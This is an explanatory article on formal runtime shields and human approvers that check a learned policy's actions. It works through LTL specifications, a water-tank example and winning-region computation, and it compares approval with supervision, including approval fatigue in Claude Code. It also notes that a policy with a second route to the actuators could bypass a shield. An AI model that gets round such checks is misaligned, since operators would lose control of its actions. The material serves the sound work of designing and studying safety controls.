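# Formal Runtime Shields and Human Approvers as Constraints on Learned Policies

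## Two ways to check a learned policy's actions

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Such policies can control robot arms, drones and driving systems. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters what it will do in every situation. One response is to leave the policy unchanged and check its actions before they take effect. The check can be a shield, a program that engineers compute from a specification (a precise statement of which sequences of events they allow) and an environment model (a simplified description of how the world can respond to actions). It can also be a human approver, a person who must consent to an action or who can block it in time.

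### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment and uses its current policy to pick an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a package in a town. The map is a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are north, east, south and west, and the drone earns a reward for reaching its target. The wind blows from the southwest, so a move north sometimes carries the drone northeast.

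The standard mathematical description of such a setting is a Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. For instance, if the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p and in 5B, which is a building, with probability 1 − p. The agent does not know these probabilities when it starts. It tries to maximise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

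To find out which actions earn high reward, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Later it can exploit what it has learned. Early in training, a drone may therefore fly more or less at random, which could endanger people below unless the training takes place in a simulator.

### Why a penalty does not rule an action out

A large negative reward for crashing helps, but only after the drone has crashed. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out that a model-free agent (one that builds no model of its environment) avoids a catastrophic action only once it has tried that action or a similar one. Learning this way is fine for many mistakes, but Saunders and colleagues distinguish merely poor actions, such as driving slowly, from catastrophic ones, such as hitting a pedestrian, which nobody would accept even on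 the first day of training.

A policy that maximises expected return will risk a penalty when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. Suppose the drone loses 1 point per step, a narrow gap between two buildings saves 12 steps, and wind blows the drone into a wall on 2% of its trips through the gap. With a crash penalty of 500 points, the expected loss from crashing is 10 points, less than the 12 saved, so the best policy under that reward takes the gap. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the choice, but the designer would need to know the crash risk and the number of steps saved beforehand. If the penalty is extremely high and every route carries some small risk, the best policy may be to stay on the ground.

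Two technical details weaken penalties further. Discounting reduces the weight of a penalty that comes long after the gain that led to it. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its nominal penalty. Some training set-ups also clip every reward to +1 or −1, so, as Saunders and colleagues note, no single penalty can outweigh everything else the agent stands to earn.

Crashes during training in simulation hurt nobody, but the simulator must resemble the world, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks. Starting from human demonstrations gives a safer first policy, but any deviation from the demonstrator can still be unsafe, and further reinforcement learning can introduce new bad behaviour. Both methods reduce the number of dangerous actions a policy proposes, and a check is meant to catch those that remain.

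### Propose, check, act

Ordinarily, a learned policy's actions go straight to the environment. When a check is added, the policy only proposes an action, which the check allows, blocks or replaces. The environment then responds to whatever action gets through.

Control engineers call the automatic version a safety filter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide it into a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it fails the check, and a fallback policy that keeps the system safe. The monitor's output can be a single number, such as the safety margin in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), where the proposed action passes if the margin exceeds a set minimum. To override an action, a filter can switch to the fallback outright, which in principle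 restricts the policy least but can make a machine move in jerks when the policy keeps driving it towards the limit. Or it can use the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which Wang and colleagues describe as smoother.

Neither check requires knowing how the policy works inside. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box, and *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) treats the agent the same way when a person intervenes. It places a "protocol program" between the agent and the environment, which consults a person and lets them change the actions that reach the environment and the states and rewards that reach the agent. A shield and a person can therefore occupy the same position, which makes it sensible to compare them.

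A runtime monitor, a program that reads a system's behaviour as it happens and reports whether a specification is violated or about to be, can occupy part of that position. Most monitors look only at the events so far. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) warn that a check of this kind, which changes the behaviour only when a violation would otherwise begin, may act too late for a learning system. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal happens. The drone faces the same problem in cell 4A. The cell is empty, so a monitor that checks only for collisions reports nothing there, but a move north or east from 4A can end in the building at 5B if the wind pushes the wrong way.

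Before the drone flies, engineers work backwards from the building cells to find every cell from which the wind could force a crash. The shield then blocks any move that could end in one of those cells, so it may turn the drone away several cells short of the wall. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe, so the policy might pick "east" and the drone receive "west". Both are designed for what Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

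A human approver in the same position looks at the current state and the proposed action. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, if the person judges the action catastrophic, a safe action goes to the environment in its place and the agent receives a penalty. This has an advantage over a shield, because the person's decisions define "catastrophic" and nobody has to write down a definition in advance. An operator watching the drone's camera can refuse a move because a crane went up on Monday, while a shield that relies on last month's map would let the drone fly into it. But the operator may also approve a move into 4A, because the cell looks empty and people are not good at working out the effects of gusts three moves ahead.

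A person also has to do more to take over from a machine than to refuse an action. *UniIntervene++* (2026), on robots that learn in the real world, notes that existing systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the corrective action. An operator who only vetoes actions doesn't have to produce the correction, provided that something else supplies a safe action.

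### Missed blocks, false blocks and the fallback

A missed block is a harmful action that the check lets through, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. The flight into the crane is a missed block by the shield. The shield makes a false block if it stops a flight between two buildings on a still day because it assumes the worst possible wind. A nervous operator makes one by refusing a safe route because it looks dangerous.

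A check that relies on estimates can usually be adjusted to let through fewer dangerous actions and block more harmless ones, or the reverse. In a study on Atari games, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate a person's blocking decisions and had it block every action that scored above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer catastrophes through but blocks more harmless actions. They advise starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task. Probabilistic shields have a similar setting, which is the highest risk of a violation they allow.

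Either error rate means little alone, since a check that never lets a drone take off has no missed blocks. A missed block can cause a crash, but a falsely blocked action never happens, so nobody sees that it would have been fine. Counting false blocks therefore takes a simulation or a second opinion, and people who run such systems may well underestimate how common they are.

When no proposed action gets approval, the machine still needs a fallback action, such as braking for a car, or hovering or landing for a drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the fallback when the system is outside the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the modelled environment does. The fallback may then be a fixed action like these or the least risky action left. Wang and colleagues have a stricter requirement that the fallback policy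 keep the system inside a safe set of states, and their guarantee holds only if the system starts in that set. Landing might meet this standard over an empty field, but it would not over a motorway.

Human approval also needs a fallback, because the drone must do something while it waits for an answer. Hovering drains the battery, and the wind keeps blowing. Könighofer and colleagues note that programs must decide at once because they cannot halt the environment, and this time limit is much harder for people to meet. Saunders and colleagues accept that their scheme excludes inherently fast tasks.

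### Approval before each action, and supervision

"Human approver" covers two arrangements that are easy to confuse. Under approval, often called "human in the loop", each action waits for a person's consent, while under supervision, often called "human on the loop", actions go ahead unless the person intervenes. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI ethics, similarly defines an in-the-loop system as one that requires human input at every stage, and an on-the-loop system as one that a person monitors and can intervene in but does not directly control in real time. The guide adds that "in the loop" appears in neither British nor American formal doctrine, so its meaning may depend on who uses it.

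The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the drone's operator looks away for ten seconds, a drone that needs approval waits, while a supervised drone keeps flying. Inattention therefore delays the first drone, but lets the second take actions the operator should have blocked. Approval is safer as long as the operator reads each request. If the operator approves requests out of habit, actions go ahead unchecked, as they can under supervision, and the drone still has to wait for each approval.

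*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on software agents that carry out tasks for a user, describes two intermediate arrangements: an approver who signs off only on consequential actions, and an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Selective approval saves the approver a great deal of attention, but the agent must recognise which of its actions are consequential, and the essay leaves open how it could do so reliably. An off-switch stops the agent without correcting its actions, and a drone stopped in mid-air needs a fallback.

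Supervision also depends on time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), regards oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. It is of little use unless the operator has enough time to react and an interface that helps. A drone that crosses a cell every second gives its operator no realistic chance to approve each move, but the operator could approve the route before take-off and supervise the flight. Companies also seek waivers to let one pilot control several aircraft, according to Stack (2026) in *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and such a pilot can hardly do more than supervise.

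Claude Code, a programming agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention after enough of these requests. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users increasingly let the agent proceed without asking, but they also interrupt it more often.

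### Four questions for comparing the checks

A shield can come with a proof that the policy will never violate the specification, provided that the environment model is right. A human approver offers no such proof but can catch dangers that the model omits.

In both the crane and gust examples, the check failed to block an action it should have blocked, but for different reasons. A shield fails where its specification or model doesn't match the world or what its designers wanted, and it will fail there every time. Human approvers miss things through inattention, haste or misjudgement, so they may catch an action they missed before.

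A formal shield requires someone to write the specification and build the model, and the computation grows with the number of states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, which may still be far too few for real applications. A human approver needs none of that preparation but has to be present for every step, and Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible for a person to watch an agent for 100 million steps.

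A check that operates during training changes the experience from which the policy learns. Suppose a post-shield changes "east" to "west" and the drone reaches its target. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to "east", the drone learns to propose the move that the shield had to stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the drone actually carried out. In Abel and colleagues' approach, an agent whose move is blocked stays where it was and receives a large negative reward, with no sign that a person, rather than the environment, was responsible.

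## How a shield is computed from a temporal-logic specification

A program can compute a shield only from a specification it can process, so engineers have to turn a sentence such as "the tank must not overflow" into a formula. They usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to compute a shield for a learning agent from such a formula, and much of the later work follows the same steps.

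### Linear temporal logic

LTL treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of time steps. At each step, basic statements such as "the valve is open" are either true or false. The usual logical symbols combine them: ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and → "if … then". Four further operators concern time:

- X p ("next") means that p is true at the next step.
- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later step.
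- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until") means that q is true now or at some later step, and that p is true at every step before then.

For a delivery drone, G ¬crash rules out any crash, F delivered requires the package to arrive eventually, and ¬takeoff U clearance keeps the drone on the ground until it has clearance. Engineers can also nest the operators. An example from Alshiekh and colleagues is G(r ∨ X g), which holds if, at every step, r is true or g is true at the next step. If r stands for "the road is clear" and g for "the car is braking", then whenever the road isn't clear, the car must be braking at the next step.

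G ¬crash is a safety property because any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. F delivered is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, because the package might still arrive later. The construction below works only for safety properties, but adding a deadline often turns a liveness property into a safety property. For instance, "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is a safety property because any failure can be detected once the 30 minutes are over.

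### The water-tank specification

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The agent has to learn because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

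With one time step per second, the specification has four parts, which all have to hold:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry. |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows. |
| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | A valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds. |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | A valve that has just opened stays open for two more seconds. |

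The table does not include energy, so the shield plays no part in saving it. The policy can save energy in any way that follows the four rules.

### From the formula to two automata

An automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each new observation. A safety automaton also marks some of its states as safe, and a run satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves them. Standard algorithms can translate any LTL safety formula into such an automaton. For the tank, the automaton has to track how long the valve has kept its current setting. Six states are enough, because the valve is either open or closed and must stay that way for two, one or zero more seconds. If the valve switches too early, or if the level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres, the automaton enters an error state.

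Engineers build a second automaton, the environment model, to track the water level, because the first contains nothing about how water behaves. If the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 flows out each second, so the level rises by 0 to 2 litres. If the valve is closed, the level falls by 0 to 1 litre per second.

Alshiekh and colleagues define when such a model is acceptable. An observer function f assigns each real state of the environment a label, such as the water level, and the automaton reads pairs of labels and actions. The automaton is an abstraction of the environment if every sequence that the real environment can produce keeps it within its safe states. The model may allow events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. It needs no probabilities, so an engineer who knows only that the inflow lies between 1 and 2 litres can still write it down. It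 can also be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

### The two-player game

The next step combines the automata by running them in parallel. Each state of this product is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m is a state of the model. The product becomes a two-player game in which the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action. The environment is modeled as an opponent only to calculate the worst case.

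The system wins if the play stays forever in the set

(F × M) ∪ (Q × (M \ F′)).

Here Q and M are the state sets of the specification automaton and the model, and F and F′ are their safe states. F × M contains the pairs in which the specification still holds, and Q × (M \ F′) contains those in which an observation has contradicted the model, such as a jump of five litres in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues call the latter "paradise" states, because the system wins automatically on reaching them. Without this rule, the environment player could win with physically impossible moves, and there might be no shield to compute. However, the rule also means that the shield guarantees nothing once the real tank has departed from the model.

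After Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the error states into one and all the paradise states into another, the tank game has 602 states. Six valve conditions times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states, would account for this number.

### Computing the winning region backwards

As in the drone example, the algorithm works backwards from the errors to find the dangerous states, from which the environment can force an error whatever the system does. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write one step of the calculation as an operator on sets of states:

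CPre(S) = {s : there is an action for which every modelled outcome lies in S}.

The calculation starts with S₀, the set of all non-error states, and repeatedly computes Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∩ CPre(Sᵢ). Each round removes the states from which no action is certain to lead back into the current set. Since the sets only shrink and the game is finite, the calculation eventually reaches a fixpoint, where a round removes nothing. The remaining states are the winning region.

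*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes an efficient way to program this. The program keeps a list of permitted actions for each state and deletes any action that could lead to a dangerous state. When a state's list becomes empty, that state is dangerous too, and the program then checks the states that lead to it. It can delete each action only once, so it must terminate. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

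In the tank game, with the level in whole litres, the first round removes the states in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second and the level is 98 or 99. The only legal action there is to leave the valve open, and 2 more litres could bring the level to 100. It also removes the states in which the valve must stay closed and only 1 litre is left. The second round looks one second further back. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds at level 96, the level could be 98 after the first of them, and 98 is already dangerous. A third round removes nothing, because in every other state the system still has a good action. The dangerous states are therefore these:

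| Valve | Dangerous levels (litres) | Worst case at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Must stay open 2 more seconds | 96–99 | 96 + 2 × 2 = 100 |
| Must stay open 1 more second | 98–99 | 98 + 2 = 100 |
| Must stay closed 2 more seconds | 1–2 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |
| Must stay closed 1 more second | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report follow from this. If the valve opens at level 93, the level after the compulsory three seconds is at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is below 100. From 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve at level 4 leaves at least 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 litre, but closing it at level 3 could empty the tank, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds can stay closed below 4 litres, but at 1 litre the shield forces it open, and it must then stay open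 until the level is back to 4.

The numbers 93 and 4 do not appear in the specification. A competent engineer could have worked them out by hand for a single tank, but this soon becomes unrealistic with several valves, delays and rules that interact.

### Pre-shield and post-shield

Both types of shield use the same winning region W. Let g be the current state of the game, l the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) the state to which action a leads. (In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system sees the observation before it acts, which shifts the bookkeeping by half a step but doesn't change the result.)

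A pre-shield takes g and l and gives the policy the set of all actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W. After the policy chooses an action, the shield must receive that action to update its state.

A post-shield takes g, l and the policy's chosen action a. If δ(g, l, a) is in W, it sends a to the environment. Otherwise it sends some action a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W. At level 95, when the valve has been closed for a long time, a pre-shield offers the policy only "close", while a post-shield lets "close" through and replaces "open" with "close".

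The tank has only two actions, so the replacement for an unsafe action is always the other one. With more actions, the designer has to decide which safe one the shield uses. In the basic construction, the choice is arbitrary but fixed. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe action on the list and goes outside it only if every action on it is unsafe. For a robot whose actions are speeds and turning rates, Corsi and colleagues use the safe action closest to the proposed one. They note that this may not be the best choice in the long run, and regard finding the best replacement as an open problem.

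A post-shield also works with a policy that can't be changed, because the policy doesn't need any input from the shield. A pre-shield works only with a policy that can accept a list of permitted actions.

### The proofs of correctness and minimal interference

A shield is correct if the shielded system never violates the specification and the shield always leaves at least one action. The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. If the game is in the winning region, then by definition, for every observation that can come next there is an action that keeps the game there, so the shield has something to allow. The shield allows only such actions, so the game is still in the winning region one step later, and the same argument applies. The winning region contains no error states, so the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the model has reached its own, which means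 the real environment has done something the model excludes.

The argument holds only if the system starts inside the winning region. If the tank starts at 99 litres and the valve has just opened, no shield can guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends weakening the safety requirements, if possible, when no safe action exists.

To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues take an action that the shield has blocked and construct a second environment in which allowing it would have been a mistake. This environment fits the model and everything observed so far, and it gives every next step that the model allows a positive probability. Because the action leads out of the winning region, the environment player can force a violation with moves that the model allows. The specification is a safety property, so the violation comes after finitely many steps. Each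 of these steps has a positive probability, so the whole sequence does too, and a violation could follow whatever the policy did next. Observations so far fit both environments, so any shield that is correct for every environment that fits the model must also block the action.

Both proofs hold only for the model. If a new pump can deliver 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could hold 102 three seconds later. A model that is too cautious makes the shield block safe actions. If people in the building always draw at least 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres raises the level to 97 at most, but the shield forbids it anyway. A shield with "minimal" interference can therefore still interfere a lot when the model is imprecise. Corsi and colleagues have this problem with continuous movement, which they divide into a grid of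 cells. Their shield blocks as little as possible for that grid. A finer grid would let it block less, but the shield would take longer to compute.

### How a shield differs from a runtime monitor

Suppose a policy opens the valve at level 97. A runtime monitor consisting only of the specification automaton reports no violation, because the level is in range and the valve has been closed for long enough. A second later, the level may be 99, and the valve must stay open for two more seconds. Keeping it open may make the tank overflow, and closing it breaks the three-second rule. As with the drone in cell 4A, the policy can no longer guarantee that it will meet the specification, even though the monitor has not yet reported a violation.

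Unlike a shield, this kind of monitor needs no environment model or backward calculation, so engineers can use one even when they can't predict how the environment will respond. A monitor is enough when a violation does no immediate harm and someone can still correct it, as when a room gets slightly too warm.

### Origins in hardware design

Shields come from chip design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for circuits that are too complex to verify, or that come from another company without source code. Engineers attach a small second circuit that enforces a few critical properties, instead of proving that the whole circuit is correct.

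Bloem and colleagues describe earlier methods for enforcing properties while a program runs. One halted the program at a violation, another suppressed or inserted actions, and a third held actions back until they were shown to be safe. None of these suits a circuit that must produce an output at every clock tick, because its shield has to correct a wrong output at once, without knowing what comes next.

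Bloem and colleagues' main example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. They planted two bugs in a controller. In rare cases it switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and when an emergency vehicle came it turned only the highway red. The shield corrected both errors by giving both roads red, and it changed nothing else in the run they show. The tool generated the shield, which has 41 logic gates and five memory cells, in a fraction of a second.

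These early shields were also designed to hand control back to the circuit quickly. A "k-stabilizing" shield may deviate from the circuit's output for at most k steps in a row after an error. If a second error occurs in that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the properties but no longer minimizes deviations. After a correction, the shield can't determine which of the permitted outputs a correct circuit would have given, so it tracks all the possibilities until later outputs narrow them down. This makes the worst-case computing time grow exponentially with the number of states in the specification. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem because they continue from the state the executed action leads to.

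In tests on a bus arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may send data, computing a shield took 0.1 seconds for a specification with 12 states and 65 seconds for one with 15 states. For a specification with 17 states and more output signals, the computation was unfinished after an hour. Longer deadlines can also increase the time. For one common LTL pattern, raising the deadline from 12 to 16 steps increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds, but for another, even a deadline of 256 steps took only about half a minute. Bloem and colleagues argue that these increases matter little in practice because the critical properties are usually few and simple. That may well be true of chips, but a robot's shield also has to include a model of the robot's surroundings.

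### Computing cost

Computing time grows linearly with the size of the game, but it can still become long because every new feature multiplies the number of states. One drone on a 20 × 20 grid has 400 possible positions. Two drones have 160,000 combinations of positions, and three have 64 million.

Engineers therefore leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learned to drive around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area. Its shield used only which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and took two seconds to compute. The shield for the water tank took less than a second, and shields for two small grid worlds took 0.6 and 2 seconds.

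Some features are hard to leave out. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked and doomed if it is going fast, so a shield that knows only the car's position isn't enough. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). With positions s at successive time steps of length Δ, the acceleration is

(sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂) / Δ²,

which depends on three positions in a row. In general, a limit on the k-th derivative of position concerns k + 1 successive positions. The obvious solution is to treat each sequence of k + 1 positions as one state of the game, but with 1,000 positions, a limit on acceleration would already mean a billion sequences. Cano and colleagues prove that it is enough to store the last k positions, and that in some games no shield can manage with fewer.

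Starting with the simplest limits reduces time and memory further. If the car's speed already makes a pair of positions dangerous, the method can skip the longer sequences that end in that pair. On a 20 × 20 grid with limits on five derivatives, the obvious method took 53 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes of memory, storing one position fewer took 8 seconds, and working upwards from the simplest limits took 2.5 seconds and 0.13 gigabytes. The reduction depends on how much the simpler limits rule out. In one test on a 540 × 120 grid they ruled out nothing, and all three methods exceeded the one-minute time limit.

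Memory is also a problem when the shield is in use, since it may have to store a list of allowed actions for every state. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and solves the game on them. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool can compress the table of allowed actions into a much smaller decision tree. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts so that several processors can work on the shield at once.

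### Computing the shield while the system runs

An offline shield covers every state in advance, including many the system never visits. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes safety only for the states the system may soon reach. In its example, a service robot moving along a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction before the next junction, so the shield can use that time to check each option. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon, and calculates the probability of a violation within those steps. Such shields give a probabilistic guarantee, not an absolute one.

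The test was a two-player version of Snake in which the snakes must not collide. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute with a horizon of only 10 steps.

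The method has no upper limit on its computing time, so the robot may reach the junction before the computation finishes. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the system can safely wait, as a service robot can in a corridor but an aeroplane can't in flight. The fixed horizon is also a weakness, because an action the shield allows can lead, beyond that horizon, to a state where every option is risky.

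Corsi and colleagues address specifications that may change while the system runs. A robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a place it must avoid. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement is infeasible, because 400 cells around the robot that may each contain an obstacle give 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step is slow.

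Their solution is to compute one shield per cell in advance, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow. But one shield may allow only a left turn where another allows only a right turn, leaving the robot no allowed action. The program therefore runs the backward calculation again to remove such dead ends and every state that could lead into one. It has far fewer transitions to examine because the prepared shields have already excluded most of the bad ones. Corsi and colleagues prove that this produces the same shield as a full computation on the same model.

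The preparation took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. After that, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than starting again. The simulated robot moved in steps of 0.1 seconds, though, and a real robot moving at that rate couldn't wait several seconds for a new shield.

The robot also needs protection from obstacles it hasn't seen yet. The shield treats everything beyond the visible area as a wall, so the robot never moves too fast to avoid a wall that is really there. If a new obstacle comes into view and the new shield has no safe action at the robot's position, the old shield stays in force until a new one has a safe action for the robot's current position. This is safe as long as the obstacles don't move. In the simulations, the robot never hit anything, but it sometimes got stuck.

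### TempestPy

For years, hardly anyone outside formal methods used shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of tools. Their earlier program, Tempest, could compute shields, but it ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to load into their own software. In June 2026 they presented TempestPy, a Python library that connects to Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, so users can add a shield to an existing training program in a few lines of code.

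The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a threshold δ for the acceptable risk. The model is a Markov decision process, written in a language called PRISM. For each state s and action a, the library calculates

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P gives their probabilities, h is the horizon, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation in the remaining steps that any policy could achieve. A pre-shield offers the actions whose risk is at most δ, or the least risky ones if there are none. A post-shield replaces an action whose risk is above δ, using a fallback function that the user chooses. With δ = 0 and no limit on the horizon, the result is an absolute shield like the one for the water tank.

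The library does this calculation once, before training. It can treat other agents, such as a second robot, as opponents who always make the worst possible move. The user also has to write a function that translates the learning agent's observations into a state of the model, and a mistake there would make the shield check the wrong state.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds for which the software writes the PRISM model automatically. Any other environment needs a model built by hand, which they describe as a formidable challenge. TempestPy stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to switch to a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for a robot simulator.

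## What a shield can guarantee, and under which assumptions

The correctness proof for shields covers safety properties and assumes that the environment model is correct. Researchers in computer security had already explained why safety properties are easier to enforce, by studying what one program can enforce on another just by watching it run. Later work extends shields to liveness properties, to settings that accept a small risk, and to machines that move continuously, and each extension needs its own assumptions.

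### What a check can enforce by watching one run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies checks that examine each step a program is about to take and stop the program before it takes a forbidden one. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Such a check can use only information about the steps so far, not about what the program would do next or would have done with different inputs.

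Schneider showed that this limits such a check to enforcing safety properties, because only they meet three conditions. The rule must be true or false of each run on its own. Later steps must not be able to undo a violation, because the program might stop before reaching them. Every violation must also show after finitely many steps, or the check could never act on it.

One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The check for this rule uses an automaton that starts in a state where the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton to a state with no transition for sending, so the check stops the program if it tries to send. This works only if every step passes through the check and the program can't tamper with the automaton. A shield needs the same two conditions. For example, a policy with a second route to the motors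 could bypass it.

Liveness properties, such as a drone eventually delivering its package, fail the last condition. Stopping a program prevents it from violating a safety property it has satisfied so far, but doesn't help with liveness, because a stopped drone never makes the delivery.

A monitor can still give provisional verdicts. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, discuss rules of the form "either p is always true or q is eventually true". For a drone, this might be "either the battery stays above 20% or the drone eventually lands". While the battery is above 20%, the rule is satisfied so far. If the battery drops to 15% in flight, the rule is not currently satisfied, but the drone may still land. A standard monitor outputs "don't know" in both cases, because either run could still satisfy or violate the rule. Falcone and colleagues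 propose a monitor that outputs "currently true" in the first case and "currently false" in the second. An operator would find these verdicts more useful, but they don't enforce the rule.

### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a delivery company wants nobody to be able to tell from a drone's route whether it carries medicine. On Tuesday the drone carries medicine and follows the river. Whether the route reveals anything about the cargo depends on whether the drone would also have followed the river with a parcel of books. A check that examines only Tuesday's flight can't enforce the company's rule because it can't compare the two routes.

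Schneider gives this as the reason information leaks escape such checks. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives another example. No single key can break a rule that the cryptographic keys a program generates must be spread evenly over all possible keys.

The usual solution is a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. The company could require every drone to follow the river whatever it carries, and a check could enforce that. This would cause false blocks, because the check would also stop detours that reveal nothing.

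A limit on risk, such as "at most 1% of flights end in a collision", is likewise a statement about many flights, and no single flight can confirm or refute it. A shield can enforce such a limit only because its environment model also describes flights that didn't happen. Schneider's results don't cover checks that have this kind of information, and he left open how much more such checks could enforce.

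### Deadlines and events that nobody can stop

A check that can only halt a program can't enforce some safety properties that involve deadlines. Schneider's example is a rule that no one may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the check halts the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the check can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

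Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by dividing events into those the check can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, delivery must follow within three time units.

Both are safety properties. The check can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed, but it can't enforce the delivery rule. Suppose a request has come in and three time units have gone by without a delivery. The rule hasn't been broken yet, so the check doesn't intervene. The next event may be another clock tick, which would break the rule and which no check can prevent.

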